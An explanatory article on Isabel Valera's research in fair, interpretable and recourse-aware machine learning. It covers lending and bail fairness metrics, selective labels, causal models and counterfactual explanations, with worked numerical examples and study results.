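# Isabel Valera on fair, interpretable and recourse-aware machine learning

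## Isabel Valera's career and the concepts behind the work

Isabel Valera is a professor of machine learning at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany. In machine learning, a program works out a rule from past examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Valera studies what happens when institutions use these rules to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or which defendants a court releases on bail before trial. She is a fellow of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, whose profile *Spotlight on Isabel Valera* (2025) divides her work into fair, interpretable and robust machine learning. Interpretable methods let people see why a decision was made, and robust methods keep working when the data have gaps or extreme values.

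Valera earned a master's degree in 2012 and a doctorate in 2014 at the University Carlos III in Madrid, according to her staff page, *Isabel Valera*. She then did postdoctoral research at the University of Cambridge and at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, where her fellowship began in June 2015, according to the Humboldt Foundation. In late 2017 she moved to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, and on 1 July 2019 she became the leader of an independent research group there, Probabilistic Learning. By then she had applied her work in areas including psychiatry and social networks. She described her special focus on hiring, bail and loans as recent in Cyber Valley's announcement of the new post, *Isabel Valera appointed Group Leader of the new independent Probabilistic Learning Group*.

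According to Saarland University's *4.5 million euros in EU funding for Saarbrücken computer science research* (2022), she has held the Saarland professorship since April 2020. She is also adjunct faculty at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. She leads Society-Aware Machine Learning (SAML), a European Research Council project on designing algorithms around the goals of owners, affected people and regulators. Saarland University's *Funded Projects* lists three larger programmes in which she is one of several investigators. One of them, the Center for Perspicuous Computing, works on computer systems that can explain their own behaviour.

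Valera has worked repeatedly with four collaborators in her research on decisions about people. Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, who heads the Human-Centric Machine Learning group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, hosted her Humboldt fellowship. She worked with him, Muhammad Bilal Zafar and Krishna Gummadi to look for ways to turn legal ideas of discrimination into quantities that a program can measure and limit. Their 2017 paper on algorithms that make more mistakes about one group than another won an honourable mention for best paper at the World Wide Web conference. Bernhard Schölkopf leads the Tübingen department that Valera joined in 2017, and has worked with her on fair lending decisions and causal reasoning.

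Schölkopf and Valera jointly supervised Amir-Hossein Karimi's doctorate on algorithmic recourse, a set of actions by which a person can turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Gilles Barthe, founding director of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, came to the same subject from program verification, which proves mathematically that software does what it should. The publication list on Saarland University's page *Amir-Hossein Karimi* shows fairly clearly how they divided the work. The papers with Barthe are mostly about computing explanations with proven guarantees and those with Schölkopf about cause and effect, and all four wrote a survey of the field together. Karimi has been an assistant professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada since September 2023.

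### The loan decision

The usual example in this research is a bank loan. The bank is the decision-maker, the institution that uses the algorithm, and the applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), by Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez, Schölkopf, Valera and colleagues, describes the loan using four symbols. The features x are what the bank knows about the applicant, such as salary, education and credit history. The sensitive attribute z is a trait, such as sex or ethnicity, that defines the groups to be compared for fairness. The decision d is 1 if the bank grants the loan and 0 if it refuses, and the outcome y is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if the borrower defaults.

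A model trained on past loans turns an applicant's features x into an estimated probability of repayment, and the bank grants the loan if that probability reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on how much the bank gains from a repaid loan and loses on a default. Suppose it earns €1,000 on every repaid loan and loses €4,000 on every default. Lending to an applicant with an 85% chance of repaying then earns 0.85 × 1,000 − 0.15 × 4,000 = €250 on average, so the bank should lend. At 75%, it would lose €250 on average. The bank breaks even at 80%, so that is the threshold.

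Refusals can carry costs too. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Valera's group, gives a general formula that also counts what the bank gains by refusing someone who would have defaulted and what it loses by refusing someone who would have repaid. If each good customer lost costs the invented bank a further €1,000, its threshold falls from 80% to 4,000/6,000, or about 67%, even though the applicants and the predictions are the same. If the bank valued a correct approval and a correct refusal equally, and attached no further cost to mistakes, the threshold would be 50%, and the bank would maximise its benefit by making as many correct predictions as possible. Because the stakes here are unequal, maximising the bank's benefit is different from maximising the number of correct predictions. Much of Valera's later work rests on this distinction between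 good predictions and good decisions.

A policy is the whole rule that turns information about a person into a decision. A threshold rule is a deterministic policy, because the same applicant always gets the same answer. A stochastic policy sets the probability of each decision, so an applicant just under the threshold might have a 30% chance of getting a loan.

A bank can observe whether an applicant repays a loan only if it lends, so it never learns whether a refusal was a mistake. Researchers call this problem selective labels. It also arises in bail decisions, because a court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases the defendant.

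### Demographic parity and equality of opportunity

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan, and someone knows which of them would repay, although no real bank knows this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay | 60 | 45 |
| Would repay and approved | 50 | 30 |

Demographic parity requires that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates: P(d = 1 | z = A) = P(d = 1 | z = B), where d = 1 means approval and z is the applicant's group. Here the rates are 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala, Afonja and colleagues, 2025), another paper Valera co-authored, calls this condition statistical parity.

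Equality of opportunity requires that people who would succeed (here, repay) are approved at equal rates across groups: P(d = 1 | y = 1, z = A) = P(d = 1 | y = 1, z = B). Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro set it out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which cites earlier work by Valera with Zafar, Gomez Rodriguez and Gummadi. In the example, the bank approves 50 of the 60 reliable applicants in group A (83%) and 30 of the 45 in group B (67%), a gap of about 17 percentage points.

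The numbers are close here, but they measure different things and can move in opposite directions. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who would repay, 60 in group A and 45 in group B. Every reliable applicant would get a loan, so the opportunity gap would be zero, but a parity gap of 15 points would remain. Alternatively, the bank could approve the same 50 reliable applicants in group A, refuse everyone else there, and pick 50 applicants at random in group B. Demographic parity would then hold exactly, but the random draw would pick only about half of the 45 reliable applicants in group B, and the opportunity gap would double to about 33 points.

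That second case is a serious objection to demographic parity as a sole standard, since a bank can satisfy it while treating one group carelessly. The argument for demographic parity is that if group B repays less often because employers and lenders treated its members badly in the past, a criterion that takes repayment as given carries that disadvantage forward. Demographic parity is attractive here because it does not depend on repayment rates, although the same property is its weakness in the lottery. Kilbertus and colleagues make the related point that a policy may serve fairness by departing from what the historical records would predict.

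An auditor can compute the parity gap from the bank's decisions alone, but the opportunity gap requires knowing that 10 of the people the bank refused in group A, and 15 in group B, would have repaid. Because of selective labels, the bank never observes those outcomes.

Conditional demographic parity, a variant between the two, requires equal approval rates among applicants in the same score band. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) illustrates it with credit scores. Suppose the bank approves everyone with a high score and one in five of the rest, and that 50 applicants in group A but only 25 in group B have high scores. Then it approves 50 + 10 = 60 in group A and 25 + 15 = 40 in group B. These are the approval figures from the table, and they satisfy conditional demographic parity. Whether that result is acceptable depends on whether the scores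 themselves are fair, which can't be determined from these figures.

None of these criteria depends on how the bank closes a gap, either. The bank could approve 20 more people in group B, or it could refuse 20 more in group A, which would help nobody.

### Structural causal models

Many questions about a loan, unlike approval rates, involve claims about cause and effect. For example, would a better-paid job or a larger bank balance have got this applicant the money? To answer such questions, Valera and her co-authors use a structural causal model, which is a graph of which variables cause which, with an equation for each variable. The version in *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) also includes background factors, which stand for everything outside the graph that affects a variable.

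Take a chain of three variables in which job affects salary and salary affects savings. Let job be 0 for a warehouse worker and 1 for a supervisor, and let the invented equations be:

- salary = €30,000 + €15,000 × job + U₁
- savings = 0.3 × salary + U₂

U₁ and U₂ are background factors, such as a knack for negotiating or an expensive hobby. They vary from person to person, average zero, and are independent of each other and of the job. So on average, warehouse workers earn €30,000 and have €9,000 saved, and supervisors earn €45,000 and have €13,500 saved.

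One can use such a model to answer three kinds of question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges as the rungs of a ladder. The lowest rung is observation. A bank sees €15,000 in an account and infers that the owner probably has a good salary, and perhaps a supervisor's job. The inference is sound even though savings cause neither, because an effect is evidence about its causes.

An intervention acts on a variable to set its value, and the causal effects follow. If someone tops up everyone's savings to €15,000, their salaries don't change. In the model, the intervention replaces the equation for savings with "savings = €15,000" and removes the arrow from salary to savings. The usual notation is do(savings := 15,000). Arrows leading out of the variable remain, so intervening on a variable earlier in the chain also affects those that depend on it. For example, promoting all the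 warehouse workers raises their average salary to €45,000 and their average savings to €13,500.

In this chain, promoting people to supervisor gives the same averages as looking at those who are already supervisors, but this doesn't hold in general. If wealthy parents helped their children both get better jobs and build up savings, supervisors would have more saved than warehouse workers partly because of their parents, and a promotion would add less than the difference between the two groups.

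The top rung is the counterfactual, a question about what would have been true of a particular person if something had been different. Suppose Ana is a warehouse worker who earns €32,000 and has saved €8,000. What would her savings have been if she had been a supervisor? Karimi and colleagues answer such questions by using the equations to find the person's background factors, then recalculating with the change made. Ana earns €2,000 more than the average for her job, so her U₁ is 2,000. Thirty per cent of her salary is €9,600, but she has saved €8,000, so her U₂ is −1,600. With job set to 1 and both background factors unchanged, her salary becomes 30,000 + 15,000 + 2,000 = €47,000, and her savings become 0.3 × 47,000 − 1,600 = €12,500. This is €1,000 below the €13,500 average under the intervention, because she saves less well than most, which outweighs her slightly better negotiating.

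The same sum forecasts what will happen if Ana becomes a supervisor next year, provided that the equations and her background factors stay the same in the meantime. (The similar term "counterfactual explanation" needs no causal model at all. It is a statement of how a person's features would have had to differ for the decision to be favourable.)

Working out what would have happened to one person requires that there be no hidden common causes, such as wealthy parents, and that the equations be known in full, including the numbers in them. The second condition is hard for a bank to meet. It can be fairly sure that salary affects savings, but much less sure by how much. If people in fact save 20% of their salary instead of 30%, the same facts about Ana imply a U₂ of +1,600, and as a supervisor she would have had 0.2 × 47,000 + 1,600 = €11,000. The graph and everything the bank has observed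 about her are the same in both cases, but a bank that required €12,000 in savings would have lent to her under the 30% equation and turned her down under the 20% one.

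## Making lending and bail decisions fair

### Equal error rates

An algorithm can approve two groups at the same rate and still make far more mistakes about one of them. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) proposed comparing the groups' error rates and called a difference between them disparate mistreatment.

Which errors matter most depends on the decision. When a court uses a model to predict who will reoffend, a false positive is someone the model marks as a likely reoffender who would not have reoffended. A court may care most about equalising the rate of these errors across groups, because they keep harmless people in jail. In lending, a false negative is a reliable applicant whom the bank refuses, and equalising the false negative rate across groups amounts to equality of opportunity.

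The name plays on two terms from discrimination law. In the paper, disparate treatment means that a decision changes with the person's sensitive attribute, and disparate impact means that decisions favour one group more often. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) points out that the key legal question about disparate treatment is whether an intent to discriminate motivated the decision. A model that ignores sex therefore passes the first paper's test for disparate treatment, but this does not settle whether there was intent to discriminate.

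Zafar and colleagues built equal error rates into training, the stage at which a model learns from past cases. A model such as logistic regression draws a boundary between the people it predicts will reoffend and everyone else, and training places the boundary to fit past outcomes as closely as possible. One could forbid any boundary that gives the groups different error rates, but finding the best of the remaining boundaries is computationally hard. The researchers used a substitute. For each person i whom the model gets wrong, they measured the distance gᵢ to the boundary, and they set gᵢ to zero for everyone else. They then required this covariance between group and distance to stay close to zero:

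(1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × gᵢ

Here N is the number of people, zᵢ is 0 or 1 depending on the person's group, and z̄ is the average of z. If the model makes more or larger mistakes about one group, the sum moves away from zero and training has to shift the boundary. Equalising only false positives means counting only those mistakes in the sum.

Valera and her colleagues tested the method on records of 5,278 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had compiled to examine a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS. An ordinary logistic regression wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years and 17% of the white ones. It missed 31% of the Black defendants who did reoffend and 61% of the white ones.

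| Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 66.8% | 18 points | 30 points |
| Zafar and colleagues | 66.1% | 3 points | 11 points |
| Hardt, Price and Srebro | 64.5% | 1 point | 1 point |

The new method lowered accuracy by less than a point, but it left a sizeable gap in false negatives, which the researchers attributed to the small training set. Hardt, Price and Srebro's method, which sets a separate threshold for each group after training, nearly closed both gaps but lowered accuracy more. It also requires each person's group at the moment of decision, which privacy or discrimination law may rule out. The new method can work without that information, although Zafar and colleagues let the model use race in this test. On artificial data, leaving out the sensitive attribute lowered accuracy by about five more points.

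Equal error rates also conflict with the reasonable demand that a risk score mean the same thing in each group. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed at about the same time that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect model can meet this demand and also equalise both error rates. Reoffending rates did differ in the Florida data, at 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a court has to choose between the two goals.

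A bank faces a more basic difficulty, because it can calculate error rates only if it knows which past decisions were right. Zafar and colleagues warned that hiring and lending records may reflect biased human judgements. A bank also has no outcomes for the applicants it refused.

### Selective labels and random approvals

Kilbertus and colleagues studied what happens when a bank keeps retraining its model on only the loans it grants. They write the value of a policy π to the bank, its utility, as:

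u(π) = E[π(x, z) × (P(y = 1 | x, z) − c)]

Here π(x, z) is the probability that the policy approves an applicant, P(y = 1 | x, z) is their true probability of repaying, and E is the average over all applicants. The cost c is the bank's break-even probability. If c is 0.8, approving someone with an 85% chance of repaying adds 0.05, and approving someone with a 75% chance subtracts 0.05. To include fairness, the researchers subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the gap in approval rates between groups. A bank that knew every true probability could do no better than a threshold rule, with separate thresholds for each group if fairness required it, but real banks have only estimates.

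An imaginary bank earns €1,000 on a repaid loan and loses €1,000 on a default, so its threshold for lending is a 50% chance of repayment. Each year 1,000 people from one group apply, and the bank cannot tell them apart. It believes that 40% would repay, which would mean an average loss of €200 per loan, so it refuses them all. In fact 70% would repay, and the average loan would earn €400. Each year the bank gives up €400,000, and 700 people who would have repaid go without a loan. Because the bank never lends to this group, it collects no repayment data that could correct its estimate, and retraining on its records gives 40% again.

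Suppose the bank lends to 5% of the group at random. About 35 of the 50 borrowers repay, while the bank expected 20. Such a difference would almost never arise by chance, so the bank raises its estimate of the repayment rate to about 70% and starts lending to the whole group. If the original estimate of 40% had been right, the trial would have cost the bank about €10,000.

Kilbertus and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a bank starts with a threshold stricter than the best one, and retraining never leads it to approve anyone the old rule would have refused, it never reaches the best policy, however many loans it observes. Learning methods that change a model only when they find an error meet the second condition once the model fits every loan on record.

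A bank doesn't always get stuck with a poor lending rule, since a model can sometimes extrapolate from approved applicants to refused ones. In a simulation with US credit scores, a lender that began with a lenient threshold learned a nearly optimal rule. A lender that began by requiring a score of 650 or more made essentially useless decisions, even with a sample of 10,000 applicants. Those decisions satisfied demographic parity, so an auditor who only compared approval rates between groups would have missed the problem.

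The remedy is an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. The bank then corrects for its unrepresentative sample by dividing each outcome by the probability of approval. In the example, each borrower had a 5% chance of approval, so each represents 20 applicants, and the 35 repayments represent 700 among the 1,000 applicants. With enough data of this kind, a bank can get as close as it likes to the best policy. In each round, the researchers' algorithm makes decisions, observes the outcomes of the approvals, and adjusts the policy to raise utility minus the fairness penalty.

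They ran it for 200 rounds on the COMPAS records, with release on parole as the favourable decision. A deterministic threshold rule did slightly better at first. After about 100 rounds, the exploring policies had accumulated more utility, even after subtracting their losses from exploration, and they had smaller gaps in approval rates without any fairness penalty. With a strong enough penalty they reached full demographic parity, but utility fell. They treated the COMPAS records as ground truth, although the records probably suffer from selective labels too.

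The obvious objection to random approvals is that they are costly and arbitrary. Kilbertus and colleagues agree that deciding every case by coin flip would be unacceptable. One of their policies approves everyone above the threshold and randomises only below it, so everyone whom a threshold rule would approve still gets a loan, and so do some people it would refuse. That answers much of the objection in lending, but a default harms the borrower as well as the bank, and two identical applicants can still get different decisions. Approving every twentieth applicant below the threshold would avoid randomness, but it would be just as arbitrary for the applicants. Approving fewer of them lowers the cost but also slows the learning, and the invented bank would learn little from five loans.

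Exploration is harder to justify in bail decisions, because it means releasing some people whom the court believes to be dangerous, and they may harm others. The researchers leave open whether this is ethical. Their results make a good case for some exploration in lending, but a much weaker one in criminal justice.

### Fairness when decisions change people

Kilbertus and colleagues treat the pool of applicants as fixed. But a loan changes the borrower's credit score, which rises with repayment and falls with default, so a rule that looks fair each year may not keep the groups equal over time. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study a lender that must stay fair over many rounds but sees outcomes only for the people it approves.

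Such a lender can't measure fairness from approved applicants alone. Every reliable applicant among them got a loan, whatever their group, so the measured gap in equality of opportunity is always zero.

The lender can instead use a model to predict the missing outcomes, but errors in the predictions then distort the measured gap. For the difference between two groups' repayment rates, the researchers show that:

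observed gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Here r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and ε is the average prediction error among those refused. If the invented bank has a second group that also repays 70% of the time, and predicts that group correctly, the true gap is zero. But the bank refuses everyone in the misjudged group (r₁ = 1) and underestimates their repayment rate by 30 points (ε₁ = −0.3), so it observes a gap of 30 points. If it lent to a random half of them, it would have real outcomes for that half, and the observed gap would shrink to 15 points. Errors in the other direction could hide a real gap. Related formulas cover equality of opportunity and accuracy parity, which compares how often decisions match outcomes in each group.

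A bank willing to tolerate a true gap of 5 points can therefore accept an observed gap of up to 2.5 points, provided the prediction bias (the term in brackets) is also at most 2.5. Equality of opportunity needs stricter limits. Since the bank can't see its errors on people it refused, Valdrighi and colleagues estimate an upper limit from approved applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble the refused ones. The limit tightens as the bank makes more loans and loosens as approved and refused applicants become less alike.

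Their algorithm, SELLF, turns these conditions into penalties in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and reward. The program loses reward when the observed gap exceeds half the tolerance. It also loses reward when approved and refused applicants become too different, which encourages exploration. The researchers compared SELLF with an agent trained only to maximize reward and with a fairness algorithm that was given every outcome, including those of refused people. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money, and the tolerance was 5 points.

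| Agent | Lending: gap, money | Bail: gap, money | School admission: gap, money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 38 points, 1,625 | 9 points, 999 | 15 points, 1,220 |
| Sees all outcomes | 5 points, 1,157 | 8 points, 920 | 12 points, 1,069 |
| SELLF | 3 points, 1,246 | 5 points, 991 | 12 points, 1,132 |

Each column uses a different fairness measure: equality of opportunity for lending, accuracy parity for bail, and equal qualification for school admission. SELLF's lending gap of 3 points (5 in the paper's text) is a large improvement on the gaps of 30 to 41 points for three other algorithms that could also see outcomes only for approved applicants. However, fairness greatly reduced SELLF's gain, to 246 units, about 60% less than the reward-only agent's 625. The agent that sees everything runs a different algorithm, so its results are not an upper limit on performance, and SELLF could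 beat it on bail with less information.

The method needs every kind of refused applicant to have had some earlier chance of approval. A version that broke this rule by refusing everyone whose chance was below 25% still kept the lending gap to 5 points. In the plain-language summary of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* for the ICML conference, the researchers write that their results prove it is possible to deploy fair AI "in real-world scenarios". The results can't prove that, because all three environments are simulations with simple rules for how people change, such as a credit score that moves by one step per loan.

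### Unfair loan terms

A bank that approves a loan also sets its amount, duration and interest rate, and these treatment decisions affect whether the borrower can repay. Many fairness studies count loan terms among the applicant's features, alongside salary and savings, even though the bank largely sets them. Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, separate loan terms from the applicant's features in a causal graph. In the graph, sex can affect features such as salary, both can affect the loan terms, and all three can affect repayment.

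The researchers then ask what terms a woman would have got had she been a man. Suppose she earns €30,000 and gets a loan of €10,000. The model estimates that as a man she would have earned €34,000 and got €12,000, but that a man with her actual salary would have got €10,500. The total disparity is €2,000, of which €500 is direct and €1,500 is due to the difference in salary. The researchers also estimate whether the outcome would have changed if the same person had received the alternative terms. For these estimates, they fit a causal normalising flow, a neural network that learns the model's equations from data after someone supplies the causal order of the variables.

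They applied the method to four loan datasets. The table gives the median change in loan amount if women had been men.

| Dataset | Total | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, New York, 2017 | +$29,460 | +$6,650 |
| Mortgages, Texas, 2017 | +$19,430 | +$2,670 |
| Home Credit | +7,886 rupees | −817 rupees |
| German Credit | +253 marks | +165 marks |

In all four, women would have got larger loans if they had been men. In the mortgage data, most of the difference came indirectly, through features such as income, while in the German data about two-thirds of it was a direct effect of gender.

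Smaller loans for women might be justified if larger ones led to more defaults. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that repayment does not justify the difference, but their German results complicate that conclusion. Under women's terms, 8% of the men who defaulted would have repaid, and only 1% of the men who repaid would have defaulted. Under men's terms, 3.5% of the women who repaid would have defaulted, and 2% of the women who defaulted would have repaid. So the larger loans look somewhat risky for both sexes, and may have harmed the men who got them rather than the women who didn't.

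The researchers therefore propose giving men the same terms as women. In the German data, this would lower the bank's estimated loss on a default from 1,164 to 940 marks, and the interest a man can expect to pay from 496 to 394 marks. These are estimates from the fitted model, and no bank has tried the new terms. Some of the saving in interest presumably comes from borrowing less, which would not help a man who needed the full amount.

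These figures all depend on the assumed graph, which treats the loan terms as the bank's choice even though applicants also choose how much to ask for. If women asked for smaller loans, the model would attribute the difference to the bank. The method also assumes no hidden common causes. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an unrecorded cause of both features and repayment could distort the direct disparity, and that this is hard to check. They suggest that a bank test the predictions by offering the fairer terms to a small group of borrowers. Until that is done, the disparities give a bank reason to examine how it sets terms but don't prove that it discriminates.

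### Loan decisions by language models

A bank could also describe each applicant to a general-purpose language model and ask whether to lend, instead of training its own model. In *Accept or Deny?*, Valera and her co-authors tested ten openly available models on loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They wrote the records in several formats, from labelled fields to ordinary sentences.

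With the default format and no solved examples in the prompt, none of the ten models beat a simple logistic regression. Many gave nearly everyone the same answer, which makes a model look perfectly fair. Llama-3-8B, for instance, had no gap between men and women in demographic parity or equality of opportunity in any of the three countries. Other models had large gaps in equality of opportunity. FinMA-7B-full, a model tuned for finance, had a gap of 16 points on the German data, compared with 8 for logistic regression, and Gemma-2-27b-it had a gap of 17 points on the American data, compared with 1 for logistic regression.

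Adding up to eight solved examples improved predictions, but with some formats it created gaps of more than 10 points in the Ghanaian data, so an applicant's chances could depend on how the bank formatted the application. The researchers advise banks to keep a well-tested conventional model and use language models only as support until they do better on both accuracy and fairness. The study's accuracy results are out of date because its models are far weaker than today's, but testing several formats is still sensible.

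### Several sensitive attributes at once

The comparisons so far involve one sensitive attribute at a time, which can hide how a bank treats Black women, for example. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the idea of intersectionality to describe disadvantages that arise from a combination of attributes and aren't just the sum of the disadvantages attached to each. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera (2025) tested whether the metrics researchers use for intersectional fairness can detect such disadvantages.

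Suppose one bank approves 80% of white men, 70% of white women, 70% of Black men and 60% of Black women. Approval rates are 10 points lower for women than for men of the same race, and 10 points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants of the same gender, so the rate for Black women is 20 points below that for white men. Another bank approves 60% of Black women and 80% of everyone else. The interaction between race and gender, which is what remains after subtracting their separate effects, is 60 − 70 − 70 + 80 = 0 at the first bank and 60 − 80 − 80 + 80 = −20 at the second. Yet a common metric that compares the worst-treated subgroup with the best-treated one gives both banks the same score, 1 − 60/80 = 0.25.

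Kanubala and Valera generated artificial loan decisions with either additive or intersectional bias and applied four metrics to them. All four scores rose with either kind of bias, so a high score did not indicate which kind was present. The metrics also scored the additive dataset higher than the intersectional one. This is weaker evidence that the metrics confuse the two, because the researchers had to choose how strong to make each bias, and there is no obvious way to make them equally strong.

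Their formal definition also excludes the pattern found in the artificial intersectional data. It counts discrimination as purely intersectional only if women as a whole and Black applicants as a whole do no worse than others. The second bank, which follows the same pattern as the data, approves 70% of women and 80% of men when the subgroups are equal in size, so it doesn't meet the definition.

The distinction matters for legal claims. According to Kanubala and Valera, the law in the EU and the United States often doesn't recognize an intersectional claim unless the claimant can split it into separate ones, such as sex and race. A Black woman refused by the second bank would struggle to do that, because that bank treats white women and Black men the same as white men.

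## Telling a refused applicant what to change

Even a fair lending rule turns some applicants down, and they usually want to know what would get them the loan next time. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed that the bank give them a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a salary €3,000 higher. Ideally, the change to the applicant's features is as small as possible.

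### Finding the nearest explanation

If x̂ stands for the applicant's features and f for the model, the nearest counterfactual explanation is the solution to an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x̂) over all x for which f(x) ≠ f(x̂)

Here d measures distance. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, divide each numerical change by the range of that feature, so that euros and years become comparable, and count any change of category as 1. The distance can then reflect the number of features changed, the average change or the largest change. The bank can add constraints, for instance that an applicant's age cannot decrease.

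Most earlier methods worked only for certain kinds of model or could miss the nearest explanation. The new method, MACE, uses tools from program verification. It translates the model into a logical formula. For a decision tree, the formula lists the conditions along each path to a decision. MACE then adds the requirements that the decision be favourable, the distance be at most δ, and the constraints hold. A program called a solver either finds features that satisfy the whole formula or proves that none exist.

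Distances run from 0 to 1, so MACE begins with δ = 0.5. If the solver finds an explanation within that distance, MACE tries a shorter distance, and if not, a longer one, halving the remaining interval each time. After ten steps, MACE has an explanation within 0.001 of the shortest possible distance and a proof that no explanation is closer than a known distance. The guarantee holds for everyone for whom an explanation exists, but only for this model and this measure of distance.

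The researchers tested MACE on two financial datasets, Adult and Credit, and on the COMPAS bail records. On average, its explanations were 70%, 75% and 21% closer than those of competing methods. One competitor found no plausible explanation for anyone in the Adult data. For a model trained on those data, when the researchers measured distance by the largest single change, 84% of the nearest explanations involved a different age, and many required the person to be younger. Such advice is useless to an applicant, but it would alert an auditor to a flaw in the model, its heavy reliance on age.

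Neural networks are hard for MACE because its formula needs two cases for every unit, or neuron. A neuron usually adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. With 20 neurons, there are about a million combinations of cases. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the solver may never finish on a network of that size.

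Their alternative is mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a switch that is either 0 or 1. The search starts very close to the applicant and doubles the distance until it finds an explanation. Within a small region a neuron's input can't vary much, which leaves many switches with only one possible setting, and the program can skip the other. On networks with two layers of ten neurons, this gave explanations about as close as MACE's in far less time. It also found closer explanations than DiCE in less time, although DiCE is a generally faster kind of method that has no guarantees. On some larger networks DiCE was faster, and numerical errors made the new method miss explanations that it should in theory always find.

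### From explanations to actions

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues give the example of John, a borrower who a model predicts will default next month. His last bill was $370 and he paid $40. MACE offers several alternatives. In one, John has no bill, has paid $390 and holds a graduate degree. If John doesn't already have the degree, getting one would take years and would probably change his income too.

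Karimi and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual explanation describes where a person needs to get to, but not how to get there. A later review, *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020), separates two questions: what profile would have led to a loan, and what actions would have produced that profile? Answering the second requires a causal model as well as the bank's model. The vast majority of the more than 50 papers reviewed answered only the first.

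In an example from *Algorithmic Recourse*, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings. The bank lends if salary + 5 × savings reaches $225,000. Her score is $200,000, so she is $25,000 short. If only one feature changes, she needs either a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a pay rise would increase her savings too.

The researchers therefore look for the cheapest set of interventions rather than the nearest profile:

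minimise cost(A) over all feasible actions A for which f(x_A) is favourable

Here x_A is the applicant's profile after the actions and all their effects. It takes three steps to calculate, shown here for a rise to $85,000:

1. Abduction works out the applicant's background factors. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, and she has $25,000, so her background factor for savings is $2,500.
2. Action replaces the equation for salary with "salary = $85,000" and leaves the equation for savings alone.
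3. Prediction recalculates everything that depends on salary. Her savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

Her new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so the bank approves the loan. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the score directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings, so a raise of $10,000 closes a gap of $25,000. But the model leaves out the time she would have to earn the higher salary before she had saved the extra $3,000.

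Karimi and colleagues measure effort by dividing each change by the range of the feature. Salaries vary much more than savings in the simulated data, so a dollar of salary counts for less. By this measure, saving another $5,000 takes about twice as much effort as getting a $10,000 rise, which many applicants would dispute. The comparison between the two salary targets is more convincing, because reaching $85,000 takes less effort than reaching $100,000 on any sensible measure.

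They also tried the method on German credit records. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest explanation amounted to waiting six years. The causal method recommended reapplying after one year for a loan about 40% smaller, which the researchers count as 42% less effort, although it wouldn't help him if he needed the full amount. Across 50 refused applicants, acting on the explanations took on average 39% more effort than following the causal method when the bank used logistic regression, and 65% more when it used a decision tree. The causal method can't do worse in such a test, because it minimises the same measure of effort that the test compares, using equations that the researchers treat as true. The test therefore shows only how much effort the method could save if those equations were right.

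Advice that ignores causes can also fail outright. In another of the paper's examples, farmers learn that a rice field at a higher altitude would give a better yield. But moving uphill also lowers the temperature, which may cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that actions taken directly from an explanation are guaranteed to work in general only if the features being changed have no effect on other features.

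A causal model can also distinguish more finely between features a person can and can't change. A bank balance is actionable, and a birthplace is immutable. A credit score is in between, because a person can't set it directly but can change it by paying off debts. Interventions on an actionable feature can also differ. Someone who borrows from relatives to raise a bank balance can still save from each month's pay, so the model should add the loan to the usual savings rather than replace them.

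### When the equations are unknown

A bank rarely knows the exact equations that describe how an applicant's features affect one another. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that without the true equations, the bank can't in general guarantee recourse, no matter how much data it collects or what kind. The exception is again an action that affects no other features.

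A simpler example than theirs shows why. Suppose half of all applicants save regularly, whether or not they take a budgeting course. The course might change nobody's habits, or it might turn every non-saver into a saver and every saver into a non-saver. A randomised trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because half of each group would save either way. But the course would help a refused non-saver only in the second case.

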